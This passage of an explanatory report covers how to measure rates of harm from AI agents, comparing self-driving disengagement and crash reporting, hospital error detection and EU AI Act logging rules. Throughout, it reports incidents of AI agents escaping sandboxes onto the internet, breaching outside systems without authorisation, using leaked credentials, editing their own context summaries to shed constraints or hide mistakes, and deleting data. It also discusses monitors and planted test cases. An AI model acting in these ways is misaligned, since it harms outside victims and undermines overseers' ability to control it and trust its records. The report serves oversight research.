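Companies also chose the test roads and told their drivers when to take over. A cautious company that told drivers to take over at the slightest doubt would appear to have worse software. It could improve its takeover rate by telling them to wait longer, but that would make the tests more dangerous.

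The type of road can have just as large an effect. Two hypothetical companies each drive 100,000 miles in identical cars, which disengage once per 1,000 miles on city streets and once per 10,000 miles on freeways.

| | Street miles | Freeway miles | Disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90,000 | 10,000 | 91 |
| Company B | 10,000 | 90,000 | 19 |

Company A's rate is almost five times Company B's. An analyst could correct for road type by comparing their rates on streets alone, but the reports did not show how many miles each company drove on streets. Companies had to give the type of road for each disengagement, but they reported miles only as a monthly total for each car.

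AI companies that publish how often users interrupt an agent will have the same difficulty. Customers of different products may supervise their agents differently, as new and experienced users of Claude Code do, or give them harder tasks. Publishing the number of runs would help, but comparing products also requires the number of runs of each kind.

### California's new rules

On 28 April 2026, California approved regulations that replace disengagements with a narrower measure, though some provisions take effect later. The DMV concluded that disengagement reports had not given it meaningful information about safety. A count that mixes routine stops with dangerous failures is hard to interpret, which supports that conclusion. But the car industry had collectively opposed expanding the reports, and companies had an interest in reporting less.

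The new measure is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", a malfunction or degradation that prevents the software from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must report each failure that led a test driver to take over. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* has fields for the date, time and coordinates, and lists nine possible causes, including software, hardware, weather and the actions of other road users. The template covers tests with a driver on board and deployed cars that can ask a person to take over. For privately owned cars in non-commercial use, companies must report each failure but may leave out when and where it happened.

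According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must provide data on hard braking, collisions, miles travelled and immobilisations, when a driverless car gets stuck and needs a person to intervene. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that robotaxi companies must still meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

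These measures should be harder to distort than disengagements. A sensor can measure hard braking, and it takes little judgement to tell that a stranded car is blocking the road. But companies still have to judge what counts as a system failure, for example when the software works as designed but misjudges a cyclist. The same problem arises with agents, because an agent that deletes the wrong table may not have malfunctioned in any way that software can detect.

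The change also makes new counts hard to compare with old ones. A company that reported 50 disengagements under the old rule and 10 system failures under the new one might have cars that are no safer than before.

### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires named companies to report crashes rather than handoffs. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They cover automated driving systems, which can do all the driving under at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises.

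| | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days of learning of the crash | Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist | The same, except for towed vehicles |
| Report by the 15th of the next month | Other crashes with expected damage above $1,000, and cheaper ones if the car was alone or hit something | No report |

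A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, so the count includes crashes where the software handed control to the driver one second before impact. Counts of agent harm need a similar rule. If the shop's agent writes a deletion command and the programmer runs it a minute later, a log of the agent's own actions won't include the deletion.

A crash is a more objective event than a disengagement, but the federal data lack the mileage that California collected. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a page that accompanies the data, companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA therefore hasn't adjusted the crash counts for either, and a company may have more crashes only because it drove much further.

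Better records can also make a company look worse. Some cars transmit data to their manufacturer immediately after a crash. Other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. NHTSA warns that manufacturers that receive crash data automatically may report more crashes for this reason, and it cautions against assuming the data are statistically representative. Similarly, an AI company that keeps full transcripts and searches them carefully may report more harm than a company with poorer records, even if its agents cause no more.

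The reporting threshold has also changed. The previous version of the order required reports of all crashes involving automated driving systems, but the current one leaves out some minor ones, such as when another car hits a robotaxi and only scratches it. This change could partly explain a fall in reported crashes after June 2025.

These gaps matter less for the order's purpose. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, written to extend the reporting for another three years, describes the order as a way to find possible safety defects. A few similar crashes can justify an investigation even if nobody knows how often such crashes happen. The order also requires companies to report crashes, so NHTSA depends less on voluntary cooperation than a hospital's voluntary reporting system does.

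### Transcripts, charts and crashes

The underreporting found in hospitals probably also occurs with AI agents. Hospital staff are trained, work alongside patients and have formal reporting channels, yet they reported about 1% of the events in Classen and colleagues' study. Users of AI agents have less training and often no such channel, so there is little reason to expect them to report most of the harm they see. OpenAI's monitor, like the hospital chart review, found cases that nobody had reported.

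Agent transcripts are in some ways much better than hospital charts. A nurse writes notes after the fact and may leave out a mistake or never notice it. The agent's scaffold normally stores each command as the agent issues it, along with the reply. Searching transcripts is therefore closer to direct observation, which finds more harm in hospitals than chart review does. Software can also read every transcript, while no hospital can afford to have nurses review every chart.

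But a patient's chart tracks the person who may be harmed. If a drug damages the patient's kidneys, the next blood test in the chart will probably show it. Reviewers of an agent's transcript may know exactly what the agent did but have nothing like a blood test to show whether it harmed anyone, because the people it harms are often somewhere else. Anthropic's record of the visa applications, for example, couldn't show whether an official had wasted an afternoon on them.

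Driverless cars fall between the two. The people they injure are also outsiders, but the car's sensors usually register the impact. The injured person can see the car, and may call the police or sue the company. Under NHTSA's order, any such claim counts as notice of a crash, even if the company hasn't verified it. An agent's victims may not know that they have been harmed, or by whom. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. If the online shop discovers its missing table a month later, it may well blame the programmer, because the database log lists the deletion under the programmer's account.

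## When must logging be designed in advance?

A company that runs AI agents can change what its software records before the next run starts, whereas hospital researchers have to work with what staff wrote in the chart. Extra records cost money and create privacy risks, so the company should first check whether its existing logs are enough to answer the question.

### Six conditions

Existing logs can show how often an event happens if they meet six conditions:

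1. A reader can see the event in the record, including whether the action succeeded.
2. The definition is stable, so the same run would count the same way next year.
3. The logs record exposure, meaning which runs could have contained the event.
4. The analyst knows the coverage, meaning which runs the logs include, how many are missing, and why.
5. The analyst can measure how often the reviewer misses the event or flags it wrongly.
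6. The records last longer than the delay before anyone looks.

A log that fails one of these tests may still support a weaker claim. If nobody can measure how many events the reviewer misses, the confirmed events still give a lower limit on the rate, provided the number of runs is correct. If the vendor has deleted all its logs from before June, the remaining logs can give a rate for June onwards but can't show whether it has risen since the spring. Logs without a record of exposure can show only that the event occurs.

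Companies can underestimate how long they need to keep records. Suppose a vendor starts a search of its logs every six months, and each search takes two months because the first results lead to new questions. Runs from just after one search starts will be eight months old when the next search ends, so the vendor must keep transcripts for at least eight months. Even eight months is too short if somebody thinks of a new kind of harm a year later and needs to check those runs for it.

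### Testing three questions

The table applies the conditions to three questions about the coding agent from the online shop.

| Condition | How often does it run a destructive command? | How often does it exceed its authorisation? | How often does it hand over when it should? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible event | Usually, from the command and the reply | Only in part, because the log may not contain the permission | Only in part, because a missed handoff leaves no entry |
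| Stable definition | Yes, with a fixed list of commands | Only if somebody wrote down the limits beforehand | Rarely, because people disagree about when a handoff is due |
| Recorded exposure | Often, from the tools the agent had | Rarely, because it depends on what the agent could really reach | No, because nobody marks the points where it should have stopped |
| Known coverage | If the vendor counts deleted and unstored runs | The same, plus runs on systems the vendor can't see | The same, plus handoffs made outside the agent's software |
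| Measurable reviewer error | Yes, cheaply | Only for runs with a record of permission | Only if people can agree on the right answer |
| Records that last | Yes, because software can count every night | Often not, because victims may complain months later | Often not, because the cost of a missed handoff may appear late |
| Are existing logs enough? | Usually | Rarely | No |

The vendor can answer the question about commands without keeping transcripts for long. Its software can search each day's runs for the command, store only the number of matches and the number of runs with access to a database, and then delete the transcripts. Customers who forbid storage might let the software count matches before discarding the text. The search's main gap is that it can miss commands hidden inside scripts. The resulting rate also measures how often agents run the command, not how often they cause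 harm, since somebody wanted most of those commands.

Authorisation is harder to log because the log needs to contain the rule as well as the action. The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents didn't state which systems the models could attack, so later readers had no written limit to check the actions against. Writing the limit into the prompt would also have changed what the agents did. When Anthropic reran the Opus 4.7 transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A company should still tell its agents what they may do, but it can't then compare the new rate with the earlier one as if only the record had changed.

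A company can set a rule for when an agent must hand a decision to a person, so that no one has to judge afterwards whether it should have. Suppose the rule is that the agent must get approval before it changes anything in a live system. The log then needs to record only each attempt to make such a change and whether approval came first. If the agent makes 400 attempts in a month and gets approval before 380 of them, it made 95% of the required handoffs. This figure leaves out situations that the rule doesn't cover, such as ambiguous requests, so people still have to read a sample of runs to find them.

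### A record for the start of each run

Most of the missing facts would fit in a short record that the vendor's software writes when a run begins. The shop's record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What it lets an analyst do |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | May edit code and use the test database; must ask before deleting a table | Separate unauthorised deletions from requested ones |
| Access | Live database reachable, with permission to delete | Decide whether the run belongs in the denominator |
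| Network | Test connection to an outside address succeeded | Find runs that should have been sealed off and weren't |
| Identifiers | Run 4817, started by a person; subagents carry the same number | Count the run once and follow a handoff between agents |
| Versions | Model, scaffold, tools and standing instructions | Calculate separate rates before and after an update |

The access and network entries should come from a test, because copying them from the prompt would have repeated the mistake in Anthropic's incidents. The test software could try to reach a known outside address before each run and store the result.

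A single test at the start isn't enough, because an agent can open a connection later. In September, one of OpenAI's models got onto the live internet during training through a mistake in the DNS settings, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. DNS is the system that translates website names into network addresses. A test that tried only to load a web page might have recorded that environment as sealed. So the company also needs a network log of the whole run, kept on a machine that the agents can't reach.

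Keeping the network log separate also protects it from the agent. When a run gets too long for a model to read at once, the scaffold may have the model summarise its earlier steps and continue from the summary. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that altered such summaries so that it would disregard its normal constraints. In a separate case, GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries during training to cover up mistakes. An analyst who had only the summaries would be reading a version of events that the agent had edited. The scaffold should therefore store the original steps too, and the network log provides an independent check on both.

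Model versions matter for investigating incidents as well as for comparing rates. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep a change log for every model version, covering training data, learning methods and any changes to the scaffold. They also recommend that investigators of severe incidents have access to the same model in the same environment. Anthropic changed its mind about the July incidents partly because it reran the models from points in the transcripts. It couldn't have run those experiments if it had deleted the models, even with the transcripts.

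### Random samples and planted cases

The vendor should also choose some runs at random for people to read, ideally when the runs start, because staff who choose after seeing how runs end may prefer interesting ones or avoid embarrassing ones. If the software selects one run in 1,000, a million runs yield 1,000 transcripts. As calculated earlier, that is far too few to estimate the rate of a rare deletion, but enough for common events such as clarifying questions. Readers may also notice behaviour that nobody thought to search for.

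An analyst can estimate what share of events an automated reviewer misses by planting known cases. The analyst mixes transcripts known to contain the event with ordinary ones and runs the reviewer on them without labels. If the reviewer flags 48 of 60 planted deletions, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, give or take about 10 points. The analyst must remove the planted cases before counting real events.

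The examples can come from real incidents, tests in which staff provoke bad behaviour, or harmless transcripts edited to show harm. Real incidents are the most convincing, but they are scarce and the reviewer's designers may have already studied them. Provoked cases are plentiful, but they include only the behaviour staff thought to provoke. Edited transcripts may contain obvious inconsistencies, such as an agent deleting a table and then continuing to work as though it still existed. A reviewer could catch these cases because of the inconsistency and still miss a real deletion.

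OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face breach is in effect one planted case. Business Today reports that the company ran its new monitoring system on the recorded activity, and it alerted the security team around 30 minutes after the agents escaped. In the original events, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours later. The result suggests that the system could have given staff time to intervene, but it is very weak evidence of the system's sensitivity. A system that catches only 5% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching this one, and OpenAI built the system after learning how the breach had happened.

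The September escape is better evidence in one respect, because the monitor had to catch it as it happened. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the public heard about this case because the monitor caught it, and escapes that the monitor missed would not have produced a similar story.

An analyst should plant separate cases for each kind of event and each model. Planting 60 cases for each of four kinds of event takes a manageable 240 cases per model. Each model needs its own set because the way a model writes can affect how much a reviewer catches, as the Mythos 5 replay showed.

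A company can test whether a search covers all its evaluations by adding one marked, harmless run to every batch, then counting how many marked runs the search finds. If there are 200 batches and the search returns 190 marked runs, ten batches are probably missing. The marked runs must be added when the logs are first created, because planting cases among transcripts that an analyst has already collected can't reveal that others are missing. A marked run in the set of transcripts that Anthropic's July search missed could have exposed the gap within days.

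All of this depends on the vendor writing down the definition before counting. The vendor can store the definition with a date, a version number and the reviewer's exact instructions. If it changes the definition, it should apply both versions to the same period so that readers can see how much of any change in the rate comes from the new wording.

### Asking the people affected

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of incidents in which the developer sees the dangerous event but not the harm, because the harm happens outside its systems. Anthropic has notified everyone affected by its four incidents. To measure the harm, it would also need to ask them what they found, what they had to repair and how long that took.

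The answers may be incomplete, so it helps to ask several groups. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, pesticides and nuclear power. They cite an estimate that American aviation authorities learn of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Staff in air traffic control and related services supply 7% of all reports and add details to another 7% that others have already filed.

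For the shop's deletion, the equivalent sources would be the programmer, the database administrator and the customers whose orders disappeared. The programmer knows what the agent was supposed to do, the administrator knows whether there was a backup, and the customers know whether their parcels arrived.

Outsiders can report an agent's actions to its vendor only if they can tell whose agent it was, which Hugging Face at first couldn't do. A vendor could make this easier by sending its agents' traffic from a published list of network addresses and giving victims a contact who can look up the run. An agent that found its own way onto the internet might bypass those addresses, so these measures would help most with ordinary mistakes.

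The vendor should also contact some people who haven't complained. Suppose it asks 200 randomly chosen businesses whose systems its agents changed in July. If six describe damage, 3% of the sample noticed harm, and the vendor can compare that share with the number of complaints it received. Businesses that suffered damage may be more likely to reply, so the vendor should follow up with those that don't reply.

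### Which gaps can be repaired later?

An analyst can redo a judgement at any time if the underlying facts survive. Facts that nobody recorded are much harder to recover.

| Gap | Can the company repair it afterwards? |
|---|---|
| The definition has changed | Yes, by relabelling the stored transcripts |
| Nobody has measured the reviewer's errors | Yes, by planting cases and having people read a sample |
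| Subagents have no link to the main run | Often, by matching times, accounts and message text |
| The model version is missing | Sometimes, from billing records or release dates |
| Nobody recorded whether the network was open | Sometimes, from saved settings or network logs |
| Nobody wrote down the agent's authorisation | Rarely, because people have to rely on memory |
| The log omits the state of an outside system | Only if its owner kept a log or a backup |
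| The company has deleted the transcripts | No |

Anthropic relied on the first kind of repair when it decided in September that the July incidents involved misalignment. It has also published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse, so an outside researcher who rejects Anthropic's label can apply a different one.

Linking records works well unless the matches are ambiguous. If a vendor moved all its customers to a new model at noon on 1 July, an analyst can tell from the time of each run which model it used. If the vendor moved them gradually over two weeks, the analyst can't be sure which model a run in that period used unless another system recorded who had which model. The analyst can leave those two weeks out, but would then miss any problem that appeared during the change.

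Asking about authorisation afterwards is unreliable because the outcome affects the answers. A programmer whose agent has just deleted a year of order records is unlikely to remember telling it to clean up at its own discretion. If the deletion had done no harm, the same programmer might say the agent had been allowed to do it. The vendor's rate of unauthorised actions would then mostly measure how often users regretted what the agent did.

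Network access is similarly hard to reconstruct. A network log shows which runs used a connection, but if an agent never tried to connect, the log can't show whether it could have. The company can check its saved settings, but these can be wrong, as they were for Anthropic's environments. It could also rebuild an old environment and test it, though the fault that allowed access might depend on something that has since changed, such as another machine's address.

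### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act has three provisions about logs, which apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as the one for medical devices. The shop's coding agent probably falls under neither, so these provisions wouldn't require anyone to keep a log of its deletion.

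The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and check how it operates. For most systems, the Article doesn't list specific fields that the logs must contain.

The EU AI Act sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a police database. The logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The times give a good record of how long the system was used, and the names show that a person took part. Because the minimum includes input only for matches, an analyst could use it to check for false matches but could not find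 wanted people whom the system failed to recognise.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep any automatic logs they control. Article 26(6) imposes the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that other EU or national law can change the minimum for deployers.

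Companies must keep only the logs under their own control. If the shop used a high-risk agent that ran on the vendor's computers, it might have to keep just a short activity log while the vendor kept the transcript. Neither provision requires the two companies to use matching identifiers, so both could obey the law and still leave an analyst unable to connect the vendor's record of a command with the shop's record of the damage.

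Engineers can log much more than the minimum. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a technical guide to Article 12, recommends logging the system's individual decisions, version numbers for its data and a unique identifier for the process that produced the model. These would help an analyst separate rates by version, but they wouldn't record whether the agent exceeded its authorisation or should have asked for help.

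*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors are not enough to satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. The paper attributes many serious failures to confusion about who is responsible, poor delegation, and oversight that nobody exercises, and it recommends that logs capture these exchanges between people and AI systems. It is uncertain whether a court would read Article 12 this way, because its wording is general, but the advice is sound for measuring handoffs. IAPP makes a similar point about oversight, saying that companies should have a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and a record of what happened, because an organisational chart doesn't prove that any of these exist.

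These duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers have postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission have been drafting a more detailed standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. National standards bodies were still reviewing the draft in 2025. The finished standard would be voluntary, and following it would give companies a legal presumption that they comply with the Act only after the European Commission had cited it in the EU's official journal. It could still help analysts, because logs from different companies are much easier to combine if they share a format.

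The six-month minimum is shorter than the time it can take a company to find an incident. Anthropic's January incident came to light in August, about seven months later. If the company had deleted its transcripts after six months, the transcript of this run would have been gone by the end of July, even if the run had taken place on 31 January. The Act wouldn't have covered this run, because it was a test of an unreleased model, but failures in high-risk systems could take just as long to notice.

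### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misalignment in September, after Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over part of a German wiki. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying the framework would come "in upcoming weeks". OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with reports on six cases.

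Any OpenAI employee can now flag a possible case of unexpected model behaviour, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three publication tracks. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It has set no deadline for complex cases, which may involve notifying outsiders. Each report covers what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it will do next.

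The framework should make disclosure quicker and more consistent, but it doesn't produce a rate. ITPro quotes OpenAI's warning that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models". In one of the six cases, OpenAI found 27 instances of a model editing its summaries, but calculating a rate would also require the total number of summaries.

The choice of cases also makes the reports unsuitable for counting. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI had not disclosed the wiki activity partly because it resembled behaviour the company had already reported. Leaving out repeats is reasonable if the aim is to tell researchers about new problems, but estimating a rate requires counting them. If a company reports a behaviour once and omits the next 50 occurrences, its public list will look the same as if the behaviour had never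 recurred.

The slow track creates a further bias because complex cases will be published months after they occur. A chart of published cases by date of occurrence will therefore always show too few recent cases. The earliest of the six cases dates from October 2025, 11 months before publication. Anyone comparing one quarter with the next should wait until most of the slow cases have been published.

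OpenAI already collects some of the data needed to calculate a rate. Business Today reports that the company now monitors all of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Outsiders could calculate a rate for each group if OpenAI published the number of runs, the number of confirmed cases, including repeats, and the share of planted cases that its monitors catch.

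### Privacy, storage and security

Full transcripts contain private material, and some of it belongs to people who never consented. A customer's prompts may include source code, medical details or messages from colleagues. In its incident, Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk. If any of that data appeared in the tool results, Anthropic's transcript would contain a second copy, and keeping it as evidence would prolong the harm to those users.

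Storage is usually the smaller problem. If a text transcript takes up 2 megabytes, a million of them take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Screenshots could make this a hundred times larger. The record from the start of each run might need only a kilobyte, or 1 gigabyte for a million runs. A vendor could therefore keep the start records and event counts for years and the full transcripts for a shorter period.

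Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation becomes necessary. They also suggest longer retention in risky settings, such as when an agent makes financial decisions or can buy things through somebody's account. Keeping logs longer in a particular setting doesn't bias the estimated rate of harm for that setting, because the vendor makes the choice before it knows how the run ends. If the vendor extends retention only after an incident, the estimate will be biased, but the vendor can correct for this by also keeping a random share of ordinary transcripts, perhaps 1%, for just as long.

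Logs are also a target for thieves, because agents read passwords and access keys as they work. Mythos 5 used leaked credentials to get into a security company's database. An intruder who stole a year of agent transcripts might find thousands of credentials. Deleting secrets before storing the text reduces this risk but can also destroy evidence. In the shop's case, the analyst needs to know that the password in the configuration file was the one that opened the live database. Software can instead use a secret key to replace each password with a code, so that the same password always gets the same code. Readers of the log can then tell that the agent used the same password twice without seeing the password.

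Some customers will still refuse all storage. The vendor can count their runs and leave them out of the estimate, but it should report how many it left out. If those runs are unusually dangerous, the overall rate could be much higher than the measured one. For example, if the measured rate is 1 per 10,000, and 10% of runs are unrecorded and ten times as risky as the rest, the true rate is 1.9 per 10,000.

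### Harms that nobody defined

A log with fixed definitions of harm can miss new kinds. At the start of 2026, few companies would have had a category for agents that turn a software repository into a message board. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly. A log limited to those two categories would have left it out.

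Gomez and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested a set of rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They applied the rules to ten incidents and traced the failures through the available data, then the definitions, then the thresholds that trigger a response. A threshold works only if someone has defined the harm it applies to and someone holds the data to check an incident against that definition.

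Some harms become serious only when they add up. Gomez and colleagues describe a case in which xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images of people per hour at its peak. The whole episode rates as severe, even though each image alone might rate as a moderate harm. An agent could do something comparable by leaving thousands of slightly wrong entries in other people's databases, and a reviewer that judges one run at a time would pass every run.

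The best answer to this objection is to keep full transcripts alongside the fixed fields. The fields give a consistent count from month to month, while the transcripts let an analyst apply a new definition to old runs. If OpenAI had stored only yes-or-no fields for known violations, it couldn't have gone back to find when the message boards began. Measuring harms that build up across many runs also requires identifiers that let an analyst group the runs affecting the same person or website.

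An analyst can search only the transcripts that still exist, and only for harm that leaves a trace in them. A definition written after reading about one incident also tends to fit that incident too closely. The analyst should therefore test the new definition on runs that weren't used to write it, and should keep publishing the old count next to the new one. If unauthorised deletions stay at 20 a month while a new category adds 15 cases, readers can see that the total rose because the company started counting something else.
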